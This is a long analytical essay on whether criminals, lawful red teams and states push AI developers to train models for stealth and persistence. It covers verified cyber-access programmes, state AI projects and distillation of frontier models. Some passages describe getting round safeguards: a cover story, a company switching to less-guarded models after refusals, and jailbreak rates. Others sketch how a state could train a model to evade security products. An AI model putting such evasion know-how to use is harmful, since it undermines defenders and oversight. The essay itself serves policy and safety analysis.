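The programme has three levels of access. Defense Access is for people who protect systems or analyse malware. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation carry out authorised break-ins, imitate particular attackers and develop offensive tools. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. At every level Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and several kinds of destructive attack, but its list of banned activities does not include stealth or persistence.

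A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms with neither need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Approved firms get the standard models with looser safeguards. Going by Anthropic's description, these lawful customers, like covert users, are using abilities that Claude already has.

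Project Glasswing also gave selected organisations access to an existing model. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at hacking to release widely. Guru and colleagues describe the project as a way to study those abilities before the public, including attackers, could use them. In October 2026 Anthropic began moving the project's members to Specialized Access.

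OpenAI has gone further and trained special models for lawful buyers, announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 and GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. It trained the May model mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Most approved defenders got the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser filters, which still blocked requests for stealth and persistence.

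By August, buyers of offensive skills had led OpenAI to train for skill as well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding previously unknown flaws and combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI then used the model on a popular operating system's kernel and found more than 400 flaws that could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine.

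OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced hacking requests, and the results help explain why it didn't just loosen the filters, as Anthropic does. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with the usual filters and 2.0% with the filters for approved defenders. Almost all of the refusals therefore came from the model's training, so OpenAI had to retrain it to change them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

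Those percentages measure willingness, and the training added less skill than they might suggest. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. On a harder benchmark, Sol did best under the standard step limit. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, possibly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports.

OpenAI doesn't list stealth or persistence among the things it trained for, but one of its published examples involves a modest form of stealth. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a Mac program that decrypts browser cookies without triggering the system's security prompts. Thieves use stolen cookies to get into people's accounts, and avoiding the prompts keeps the owner from noticing.

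OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, and training it did not alter Sol. But OpenAI could reuse the practice tasks and scoring rules from that training for its next general model, and it hasn't said whether it does. General models may gain the skills even without this reuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just delayed Astra, a forthcoming general model, after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing.

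Lawful buyers have even less use than spies for an agent that hides things from the people running it. A testing firm has to tell its client exactly what it did and attack only the systems it has permission to attack. OpenAI advises these customers to isolate their agents and monitor what they do, and says it is prioritising alignment training for future models in the programme. But it acknowledges that models with weaker safeguards carry extra risks from both misalignment and misuse.

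### The same request from two customers

In this invented example, two customers want a program rewritten so that a particular security product stops flagging it. The prices, retention periods and completion rates come from the companies, and the other numbers are illustrative.

The first customer is a criminal with a $20-a-month consumer Claude account. He says he is testing his own company's security. After two months and 30 requests, Anthropic flags the conversations and bans him. It keeps the conversations for up to two years, and its Safeguards team uses them as examples of misuse, which makes the same story slightly less likely to work for the next person who tries it.

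The second customer is a licensed testing firm that OpenAI has approved to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the model's price as $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. If the firm uses 400 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens a month, it pays $5,000 for input and $3,000 for output each month, or $96,000 a year in total.

Suppose the firm also sends 200 advanced requests similar to those in OpenAI's test. Sol with its usual filters would complete about 3, GPT-5.5-Cyber about 115 and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 190. The firm can report the remaining refusals. It can also share its own test tasks, which OpenAI may use to guide how it evaluates and trains future models.

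| What training needs | The banned criminal | The licensed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $40, then nothing | $96,000 a year |
| Specification | A cover story | An open account of what the firm needs and where the model fails |
| Usable data | 30 flagged requests | Test tasks that the firm agrees to share |
| Reward | For detecting or refusing such requests | For a program that works without setting off the security product |

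The firm has given OpenAI everything it would need to train for evasion. Whether to do so is still OpenAI's decision.

The two customers could also be the same person. ReliaQuest found a seller who claimed to offer accounts from these verified programmes. A criminal who bought one would look like a professional tester, and the developer might treat their complaints as a reason to improve the model. Identity checks and monitoring make this harder, but they are less likely to stop a contractor that does genuine security testing and also works for an intelligence service. Anthropic said in an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more likely to pass on or repurpose what they got.

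### How misuse changes training through defenders

Covert users also influence training by making developers and defenders react. Developers restrict hacking requests mainly because of misuse, but those restrictions also block defenders. Axios reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to such complaints. OpenAI also argues that defenders need better tools before attackers deploy autonomous AI on a large scale. In both ways, criminals and spies helped bring about a model with stronger offensive skills, although they neither requested nor funded it.

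Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that covert use has no effect on what developers train for. It is much more plausible as a claim about direct demand, because developers usually don't learn what hidden customers want, and when they do, they train against it.

Covert use has indirectly affected training mostly in finding and exploiting flaws, a skill that helps defenders because they can fix a flaw once they know about it. Stealth helps defenders mainly when they want to test whether their own monitoring works. Red teams were already running such tests before attackers had useful AI, and often used MITRE's catalogue of real attackers' techniques to decide what to imitate. They would want AI that could evade detection even if no criminal had ever used Claude. If a frontier developer starts rewarding its models for evasion, it will probably be because a red team customer asked for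 it.

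## Which states train or commission their own models, and what for?

Governments, unlike criminals, can pay for serious training, keep the resulting model on their own machines, and tell a friendly developer openly what they want. States are therefore the hardest test of premise 4, which holds that the actors who train models are few or train for other purposes.

The known state programmes mostly train models to read intercepted conversations, handle secret documents or recognise targets. No public source describes a state programme training a model for stealth or persistence. This supports premise 4 less than it might seem to, because a state would probably keep such a programme secret.

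At a minimum, a state agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers without altering it. It can also fine-tune its copy, have a developer build it a special version, or train a new model from scratch. The effect on frontier models depends more on who does this work than on how extensive it is. An agency that trains its own model leaves other models unchanged, but a frontier developer that builds a special version for an agency takes in the agency's requirements, and perhaps new practice tasks and scoring rules, while also training the next frontier model.

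Many security services don't even run their own model, let alone train one. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that used Claude Code to monitor public opinion and query a government surveillance database. Two Iranian security units used 16 Claude accounts between them to build surveillance tools. The Russian and Chinese groups whose intrusions Anthropic documented also relied on hosted Claude models.

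### Running an open-weight model in private

States have a good reason to avoid hosted models, even ones from friendly countries. A user who was probably affiliated with China's armed forces asked Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to analyse surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which was collecting Claude's answers as training data, had secretly forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. Those requests exposed working credentials for a government database. Both users unknowingly sent sensitive material to Anthropic, an American company, which they could have avoided by running a model on their own machines.

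The Chinese police programme behind the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi seems to have taken that precaution for some of its work. The programme's ChatGPT user asked for help with a monthly report, which said that teams in the user's province had experimented with two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user's updates describe using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. They don't mention fine-tuning, and general models can already do all of these tasks reasonably well.

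The programme needed to hide, and it did so mainly by using thousands of fake social media accounts. This didn't always work. The user said that platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days.

A Chinese defence researcher, GTG-17002, used a hosted model and a private one side by side. Anthropic linked the researcher to Chinese institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Claude helped build about 16 software modules for planning attacks on an opponent's air defences. The modules calculated radar detection ranges and how well jamming would work, then ranked the targets to suppress first. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

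The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the planning software to it. Anthropic doesn't name this model or say whether anyone had fine-tuned it. The researcher may have chosen this setup so that Claude could write the software without receiving real military data, which could stay with the private model. Jamming a radar helps aircraft avoid detection, but the software did the jamming calculations, and nothing suggests that either model learned to hide.

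A state can run a model privately without a large AI industry, as Mali does. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's intelligence service (GTG-50027). The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. A language model on the agency's own premises writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from that part of the system at the operator's request.

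Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform doesn't need Claude to run, so the ban had no effect on it. The case is a reason not to rely on bans to control state use of AI. Anthropic reports only that the platform used local models, which isn't evidence of new training.

Israel's army has a chatbot, Genie, on its closed internal network. Wullman reports in *Like ChatGPT, only secret* that Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. The model can then answer from secret material it wasn't trained on. This removes one of the more obvious reasons for an intelligence agency to train a model, which is to let it answer questions about the agency's own files.

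### Small models that recognise people and targets

A Russian team, GTG-27005, set out to build a swarm of explosive drones. Because retrieval doesn't help a drone recognise a tank, the team trained an image classifier on scraped footage of combat in Ukraine. The classifier sorted images into "enemy" and "friendly", and the team listed Russian equipment to be spared. A small language model on board would decide when to attack, observe or return to base. According to Anthropic, the design allowed the onboard model to select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval.

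Anthropic judged that the team were freelancers, not a Russian state body. The team claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and two other Russian programmes, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. They used eight of their nine Claude accounts only for ordinary freelance work. If the funding claims are true, the team were state contractors, and premise 4 has to cover contractors too.

The team trained the classifier for targeting. Anthropic says they rented a graphics processor for model training, but doesn't say whether they fine-tuned an existing classifier or trained one from scratch. Either way, training an image classifier on one rented machine costs far less than training a frontier language model. Claude also helped write software to keep the swarm coordinated when something failed. This made the agent itself persistent in a limited sense, but the software was ordinary code,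 presumably meant to handle faults and lost drones. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the drones would have resisted their operators.

The surveillance company S2T appears to have been preparing to train a classifier too. S2T is an Israeli-Singaporean vendor of commercial intelligence, according to open-source research, and was probably building for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. An account operated by or for S2T (GTG-54009) gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating. The six groups included clerics, soldiers and young people.

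Anthropic mentions a "synthetic training corpus" containing invented social media accounts, and a classifier that tracked certain hashtags. This suggests that the company wanted its own model to sort people as Claude did. But Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and doesn't say that a finished model existed. The operator had also created more than 255 fake accounts, probably for later use. The classifier was only meant to sort people, while Claude had helped write the personas that the fake accounts would use to deceive them.

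Both projects trained, or planned to train, models for a narrow kind of recognition that a general model couldn't provide cheaply enough or where it was needed. A drone can't get an answer from a distant server when its radio link is jammed, and a company that wants to sort millions of posts would save money with a small model. Some spies might have similar reasons to train a model for stealth. An AI agent hidden in a network with no internet connection couldn't call Claude, and might have to run on whatever computer it had infected. A small model that was unusually good at staying hidden would suit that job, though no state is publicly known to have built one.

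### Versions that developers build for governments

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. It says it built them using feedback from its government customers and gave them the same safety testing as its other models. They refuse less often when working with classified information and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents. Anthropic suggested using them for tasks such as strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) adds that the models can run in top-secret environments.

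These customers hide their work from the public and from foreign governments, but Anthropic knows who they are and has asked them what they need. The main argument for premise 3 in the case of criminals, that the developer can't tell what hidden customers want, therefore doesn't apply here. The customers also supply money and a specification, two of the four things a developer needs to train a model for someone's task.

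Their known requests are fairly mundane. A model that won't summarise a document because it is marked secret is useless to an intelligence analyst, and making it more willing doesn't make it better at hiding. Anthropic hasn't explained how it reduced the refusals. It could have trained the model further or changed its instructions and filters. The improvements it has announced don't include stealth or persistence, but an agency that wanted them would be unlikely to let a supplier say so publicly.

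Anthropic has also said that American defence and intelligence organisations use Claude on classified networks through Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. In May 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported further deals to bring AI systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX onto the Pentagon's classified networks. These arrangements give the military access to AI, which does not in itself require new training.

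According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to set up secure facilities where AI companies can train models on classified data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until now, models could process this data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need security clearance to see it. Tests on unclassified data would come first. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would produce separate military versions of their models. Both articles rely on the same MIT Technology Review report, so they count as only one source for the plan.

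If it goes ahead, the plan would supply the data that government customers couldn't previously share. Its relevance to stealth would depend on which data was included. Surveillance reports would mostly teach a model about the people under surveillance, but records of America's own hacking operations could teach it much more about stealth, particularly if they noted which intrusions the victims had discovered. Neither article says whether the plan covers such records.

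Secrecy rules could make this training harder. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and show people only what they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that compartmentalisation "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An analyst working on Iraq, for example, should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. With retrieval, software can check an analyst's clearance before fetching a document. It is much harder to control what a model reveals once it has been trained on everything.

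An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but each would have less data and the costs would add up. This is a serious obstacle to building one model that covers all of an agency's intelligence. It matters less for a stealth model, because a hacking unit could train one on its own records and restrict it to its own members.

Separate military versions would partly protect ordinary customers' models, because the developer couldn't legally train its next general model on classified records. But the engineers with security clearances would still work for the developer, and they could learn how to design practice networks or score intrusions for stealth. They could apply those general lessons elsewhere without copying any secrets. OpenAI's special models for lawful hackers raise the same problem.

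A government version could also be harder for outsiders to check, because fewer people would be able to study its behaviour on a classified network. If its training had unintentionally made it deceptive, independent researchers would be less likely to notice. Anthropic's promise to give Claude Gov the same safety testing as its other models is reassuring, but the secrecy that protects the customers makes the promise difficult to verify.

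### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

The most ambitious state project on the public record belongs to Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained a language model on millions of intercepted conversations. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The magazine investigated with the Israeli outlet Local Call and the Guardian, whose account the Irish Examiner published as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

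Unit 8200 first tried to use an outside company's model. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to find intelligence uses for the technology. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an offline system. The army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft.

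Sayedoff said another reason for building a model was that existing ones could handle formal written Arabic but not the dialects people speak at home and on the phone. The internet had too little written dialect to train on, but the unit's intercepts could fill that gap. Even a call with no intelligence value, such as someone saying they were waiting outside a school, was useful for training.

The army wanted a model that could answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. Its mistakes could lead to Palestinians being arrested. Intelligence sources told the reporters that smaller language models had already increased arrests in the West Bank. The new model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had started using it. The reporters mention no training for intrusion, stealth or persistence.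 Such training would be odd for a model built for searching intercepts, though the same unit also carries out cyber operations and could have other models.

This looks like training from scratch, but the investigation doesn't say whether the unit started with an existing open-weight model. A model trained on only 100 billion words would be far behind leading models in general ability, since those are trained on trillions. Its advantages would be almost entirely its grasp of dialects and its access to data nobody else had.

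After the Gaza war began in October 2023, Unit 8200 got much of the expertise it lacked from reservists who worked at technology companies. Some had worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft. The head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project. Google said its employees' reserve duty was not connected to the company. If a military unit discovered a good way to train models for stealth, returning reservists could still bring the idea to a company even if they took no files.

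The project suggests that states will train a model when, like Unit 8200, they have plenty of data that developers lack and need an ability that no available model has. +972 says that British intelligence agencies are also developing language models and that the CIA has built a ChatGPT-like tool for analysing public information. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time reading huge amounts of text, which helps explain why they want these models.

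Stealth partly fits the same conditions. General models were trained on a lot of text about evasion and can already help with it, so a state has less need to train a model for it than Israel had for dialects. But the internet doesn't contain a spy agency's private records of which techniques worked, on which networks and for how long. An agency with thousands of these records would have an advantage, because no developer could buy them.

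### North Korea's hacking research centre

North Korea has the clearest reported interest in using AI to defeat security systems. Daily NK, which relies on sources inside the country, reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the military's intelligence agency to create Research Center 227. Work on it began in March 2025. Its missions include stealing money, finding ways to neutralise network security, and developing AI-based techniques for stealing information. The agency planned to recruit about 90 computer experts to write attack software, while hackers stationed abroad would carry out the attacks.

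Neutralising security systems fits the description of stealth towards targets, so stealth is probably one of the centre's aims. But the report doesn't mention training a model, and the staff could pursue all of these missions with a hosted model and a scaffold, as GTG-10007 did when it used Claude to look for flaws in a security product. The account also comes from one anonymous source in a country where outsiders can check almost nothing.

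North Korea's habits suggest that it uses existing tools. According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), the state usually takes the easiest route, for example by repurposing open-source projects from GitHub with few changes. Its hackers have generated malicious code with services like WormGPT.

North Korea may be trying to acquire the skills to do more. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities, and some look for work at AI companies. In a single day, one of them attracted interest from about 20 employers with AI-related roles. 38 North argues that these jobs give the workers training and access to technology they can steal, and it describes the new research centre as a place to bring those skills together. In 2024 a South Korean intelligence official said there were signs that the North was trying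 to develop its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. North Korea has a motive to train a model for stealth and a growing number of people who might be able to do it, but none of this shows that it has done so.

### Could a state train a model to write evasive malware?

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI could generate malware that gets past current security filters, but only if it had trained on good exploit data. The agency saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough to train a model for this purpose. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 40% to 50%.

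The centre judged whether such states have enough data, but didn't say that any of them had trained a model with it. It draws on classified intelligence, so it may know more than it published. It expected AI to help highly capable states more with phishing than with malware up to 2025. It also judged that public models had already largely removed attackers' need to build their own, especially for simple operations.

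Outflank's experiment has since weakened the condition about data, because Kyle Avery's model learned to evade a security product without any successful examples to copy. A state could do the same with a copy of the product and an automatic way to score each attempt. At the earlier estimate of $31,550 per model, including labour, separate models for 20 security products would cost $631,000, which even a fairly poor state could afford.

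A large intelligence agency could go well beyond Avery's experiment. It could start with a recent open-weight model and use its own records of how defenders caught past intrusions to build practice networks that detect intruders the same way. It could then reward the model for going unnoticed over a long operation, not only for getting a single file past a scanner. The resulting model might be worse than a frontier model at most things but better at hiding. This is the strongest form of the case against premise 4, and it requires only techniques that researchers have already described.

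Hosted models can also expose a spying operation to the developer and, through it, to governments, a drawback that most criminals don't face. When Anthropic discovered GTG-20006, it saw the group's malware and list of targets, and it shares such intelligence with governments. Anthropic would not have seen the operation if the group had used a private model. As developers publish more about the spies they catch, spies have more reason to switch to private models.

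Even a state may find that training a model isn't worth the effort. GTG-20006, which appears to be linked to the Russian state, relied on its rebuilding workflow for evasion, and Anthropic's account mentions no model that the group trained for that purpose.

When the NCSC returned to the subject in May 2025, it expected that by 2027 skilled groups able to fine-tune models, or to build "sovereign AI systems" dedicated to exploiting vulnerabilities, would get better at finding unknown flaws. This is the closest it came to predicting that states would build their own models for breaking into networks. For evasion, it expected skilled groups to use AI-enabled automation, as GTG-20006 later did.

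### What each programme is for

In this table, "unknown" means that no public source says whether anyone trained the model for stealth or persistence.

| Programme | How far it goes | What the model is for | Stealth or persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police teams | Reportedly tried open-weight models on their own machines | Monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content | Unknown; the operators hid behind fake accounts |
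| GTG-17002, China | Runs a model privately | Planning attacks on air defences | Unknown |
| Lakana 360, Mali | Runs models privately | Dossiers on phone users | Unknown |
| Genie, Israel | Runs on a closed network with retrieval | Answering soldiers' questions | Unknown |
| GTG-27005, Russian freelancers | Trained a small image classifier | Targeting | Unknown; ordinary code helped the swarm cope with failures |
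| S2T, a surveillance vendor | Prepared data for a classifier | Sorting social media users | Unknown |
| Claude Gov, United States | Special version from a frontier developer | Intelligence work with fewer refusals | Unknown |
| Pentagon plan for classified training | Special versions, not yet known to exist | Military and intelligence work | Unknown |
| Unit 8200's language model, Israel | Trained its own, perhaps from scratch | Answering questions about people from intercepts | Unknown |
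| Research Center 227, North Korea | No model training reported | Hacking, theft and defeating security systems | Stealth inferred from its missions |

Several of these programmes do great harm without stealth. Mali's can produce a file on almost anyone with a phone, and the Russian drone software was designed to kill people without human approval. They support premise 4 only because their models were built for purposes other than hiding.

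### What secrecy does to the evidence

The ten programmes may not be representative, because some purposes are more likely to become public than others. Anthropic announced Claude Gov because it wanted customers. Sayedoff described Unit 8200's project at a conference. The private models in China and Mali were discovered because the people involved also used ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers were monitoring for misuse. A team that trained a model to evade detection would have no product to advertise, and if the model were good enough, the team wouldn't need ChatGPT or Claude, so its work would be less likely to be discovered.

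A little probability shows how much the silence should count. Let p be the probability, before looking for evidence, that some state has trained a stealth model, and let e be the probability that such a programme would have become public by now. If no public trace has appeared, the probability that the programme exists becomes

p(1 − e) ÷ (1 − pe)

Suppose p, the initial probability that the programme exists, is 50%. If such a programme had an 80% chance of becoming public, the lack of public reports lowers the probability that it exists to about 17%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 47%.

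The right value of e depends largely on the size of the programme. A state would find it hard to hide all the chips, electricity and experts that a frontier model needs, but one specialist could do a small fine-tune unnoticed. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence that no state has secretly trained a frontier model for stealth, but very weak evidence that none has made a small, specialised one. US Cyber Command and the hacking units of China's armed forces, for example, would have strong reasons to keep such a model secret, so the lack of reports does little to show that they don't have one.

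Private state models may also become harder for outsiders to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic can glimpse them mainly when a state user still needs a hosted model for part of the job, such as writing code or polishing a report. As open-weight models improve, state users will have fewer reasons to use hosted ones.

For these reasons, nobody can establish the first half of premise 4, that few states train models for stealth. But the argument can still hold if some states do so in secret, as long as the results stay out of frontier models. A spy agency that trains its own copy has a strong interest in keeping the weights to itself, along with anything that would show others how it hides. This secrecy makes such a programme hard to rule out, but it also makes the programme less likely to change anyone else's models unless somebody steals or publishes the weights.

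A contract with a frontier developer provides no such separation, and the public may never learn what the agency asked for. If a spy service ever leads a frontier developer to train a model for stealth, the service will probably belong to a government the developer already works for.

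## Does copying frontier models spread the skills covert users want?

Police forces, armies and spy services in China and Russia can't sign contracts with American AI companies, but they may be able to get some of the same abilities from models that copy American ones. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of training models on Claude's answers, and found police or military users among the customers of at least two. If this copying passes on skill at hiding, covert users could get that skill even if no frontier developer trained its models for it.

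### How distillation works

The copying company starts with a student, a model of its own that has already been through pre-training. It collects a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's text, piece by piece. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

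loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The better the student predicts the teacher, the lower the loss.

Training a student model on a teacher model's reasoning often improves it more than training on the teacher's final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3% when it was trained on questions and final answers alone. On a harder set of problems, it scored between 12% and 16% with worked solutions, barely better than the 11% it reached with final answers alone. The starting score below 1% suggests that the student was partly failing to set out its answers properly, so some of the gain may reflect better presentation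 rather than greater skill at maths.

Developers can also use a frontier model to grade the answers of the model they are training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Distillation therefore falls between taking a model and training one. The company needs chips, engineers and a reasonably good student model, and it changes that model's weights, but its examples come from a model that somebody else paid to train. Unlike a hacker who jailbreaks Claude, the company keeps what it has gained after Anthropic bans its accounts.

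### How much copying Anthropic and Google found

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million questions and answers with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

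By September the numbers were far higher. The table shows the five campaigns Anthropic counted in its September report, with daily averages calculated from the report's totals. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns lasted all three months.

| Company | Its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
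| Moonshot | Kimi | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | GLM | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is the largest, but DeepSeek copied at about half Alibaba's daily rate during the two weeks Anthropic measured. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The other two companies it accused, SenseTime and MiniMax, got conversations through the reseller trade, and Anthropic gives no totals for them.

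An earlier count makes the figure for Alibaba more believable. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, The Standard reported. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million more followed by the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That average fits the peak of nearly 3 million a day in the September report, although both numbers come from Anthropic.

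But an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges during ten days in June to clean up material it had already copied. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild and judge conversations between Xiaomi's own models and their users.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a much smaller campaign in which somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it noticed the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributed such copying to private companies and researchers around the world, and it saw none of the state hacking groups it tracks directly attack its models during 2025. So the people copying Gemini were mostly not the spies and criminals who wanted help with break-ins.

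### Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills

Most of the campaigns targeted skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, is the only company Anthropic caught specifically trying to copy hacking skills.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu used public records of software flaws to build a set of capture-the-flag challenges for a frontier model to solve, so that it could train on the solutions. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, and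 Opus 4.6 mainly graded its solutions.

Fable's safeguards worked, but they moved the problem to other models. A company that wants to copy hacking skills needs only one model that is good enough at hacking and doesn't refuse its requests, much as a criminal needs only one model that can be jailbroken.

This training could help Zhipu's model more than hacking practice helped OpenAI's gpt-oss, because Zhipu's model had a stronger model to learn from. But Anthropic doesn't report how well GLM 5.3 can hack, or how much of its ability came from the copied solutions.

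The challenges taught Zhipu's model to find and exploit flaws, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they rewarded the model for avoiding detection. Anthropic doesn't give Zhipu's motive. It could have been commercial, since good hacking scores help sell models.

### Can general reasoning bring dangerous skills with it?

Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. A plausible explanation is that general reasoning helps with almost every task, but Anthropic published no data with the finding.

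The closest published test, on chemistry, is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026). In it, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found that training open models on a frontier model's harmless answers made them better at dangerous tasks, but the gain shrank quickly as the subject of the answers moved away from the dangerous one. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the study doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claim. It also supports only a weaker version of that claim, in which the copied material has to be fairly close to the dangerous skill.

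For some kinds of stealth, the copied skills are probably close to what covert users need. GTG-20006 relied on Claude's coding skill to rebuild malware, and coding was among the main skills these companies copied. A student model that learned to program from Claude would presumably also be better at rebuilding malware, if somebody gave it a similar scaffold.

Staying unnoticed inside a network is further from ordinary programming, and Dawson and Wood's tests suggest that the teacher models aren't very good at it, so student models would have little of that skill to copy.

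### Do safeguards and hidden habits transfer?

Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a model that copies it. This is certainly true of the safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers that detect misuse and the staff who ban accounts. A company that copied Claude would have to build its own.

It's less clear whether copying also spreads habits that developers train into a model, such as refusing. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-trained ones. When the prompt included examples of protecting private information, the distilled models leaked it 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary ones. But on harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often as the ordinary ones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention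 Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that even training student models on a teacher model's safe answers made them easier to jailbreak. The researchers suspect that students exaggerate small weaknesses in the teacher, in this case OpenAI's o1-mini, on which jailbreaks worked 3.1% of the time.

A company that copies a frontier model can then train the copy to refuse harmful requests, so the copy's safeguards don't have to be weak. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals, whether they came from the original model or were added later.

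People who worry about misaligned AI also worry that a student model might inherit its teacher's hidden habits along with its skills. Researchers call this subliminal learning when the training data never mentions or visibly displays the habit. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found it in agents. In one setting, unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points even though the researchers had filtered the training data. In a more realistic setting, it was 20 points higher than in a control group. The results varied a lot between training runs.

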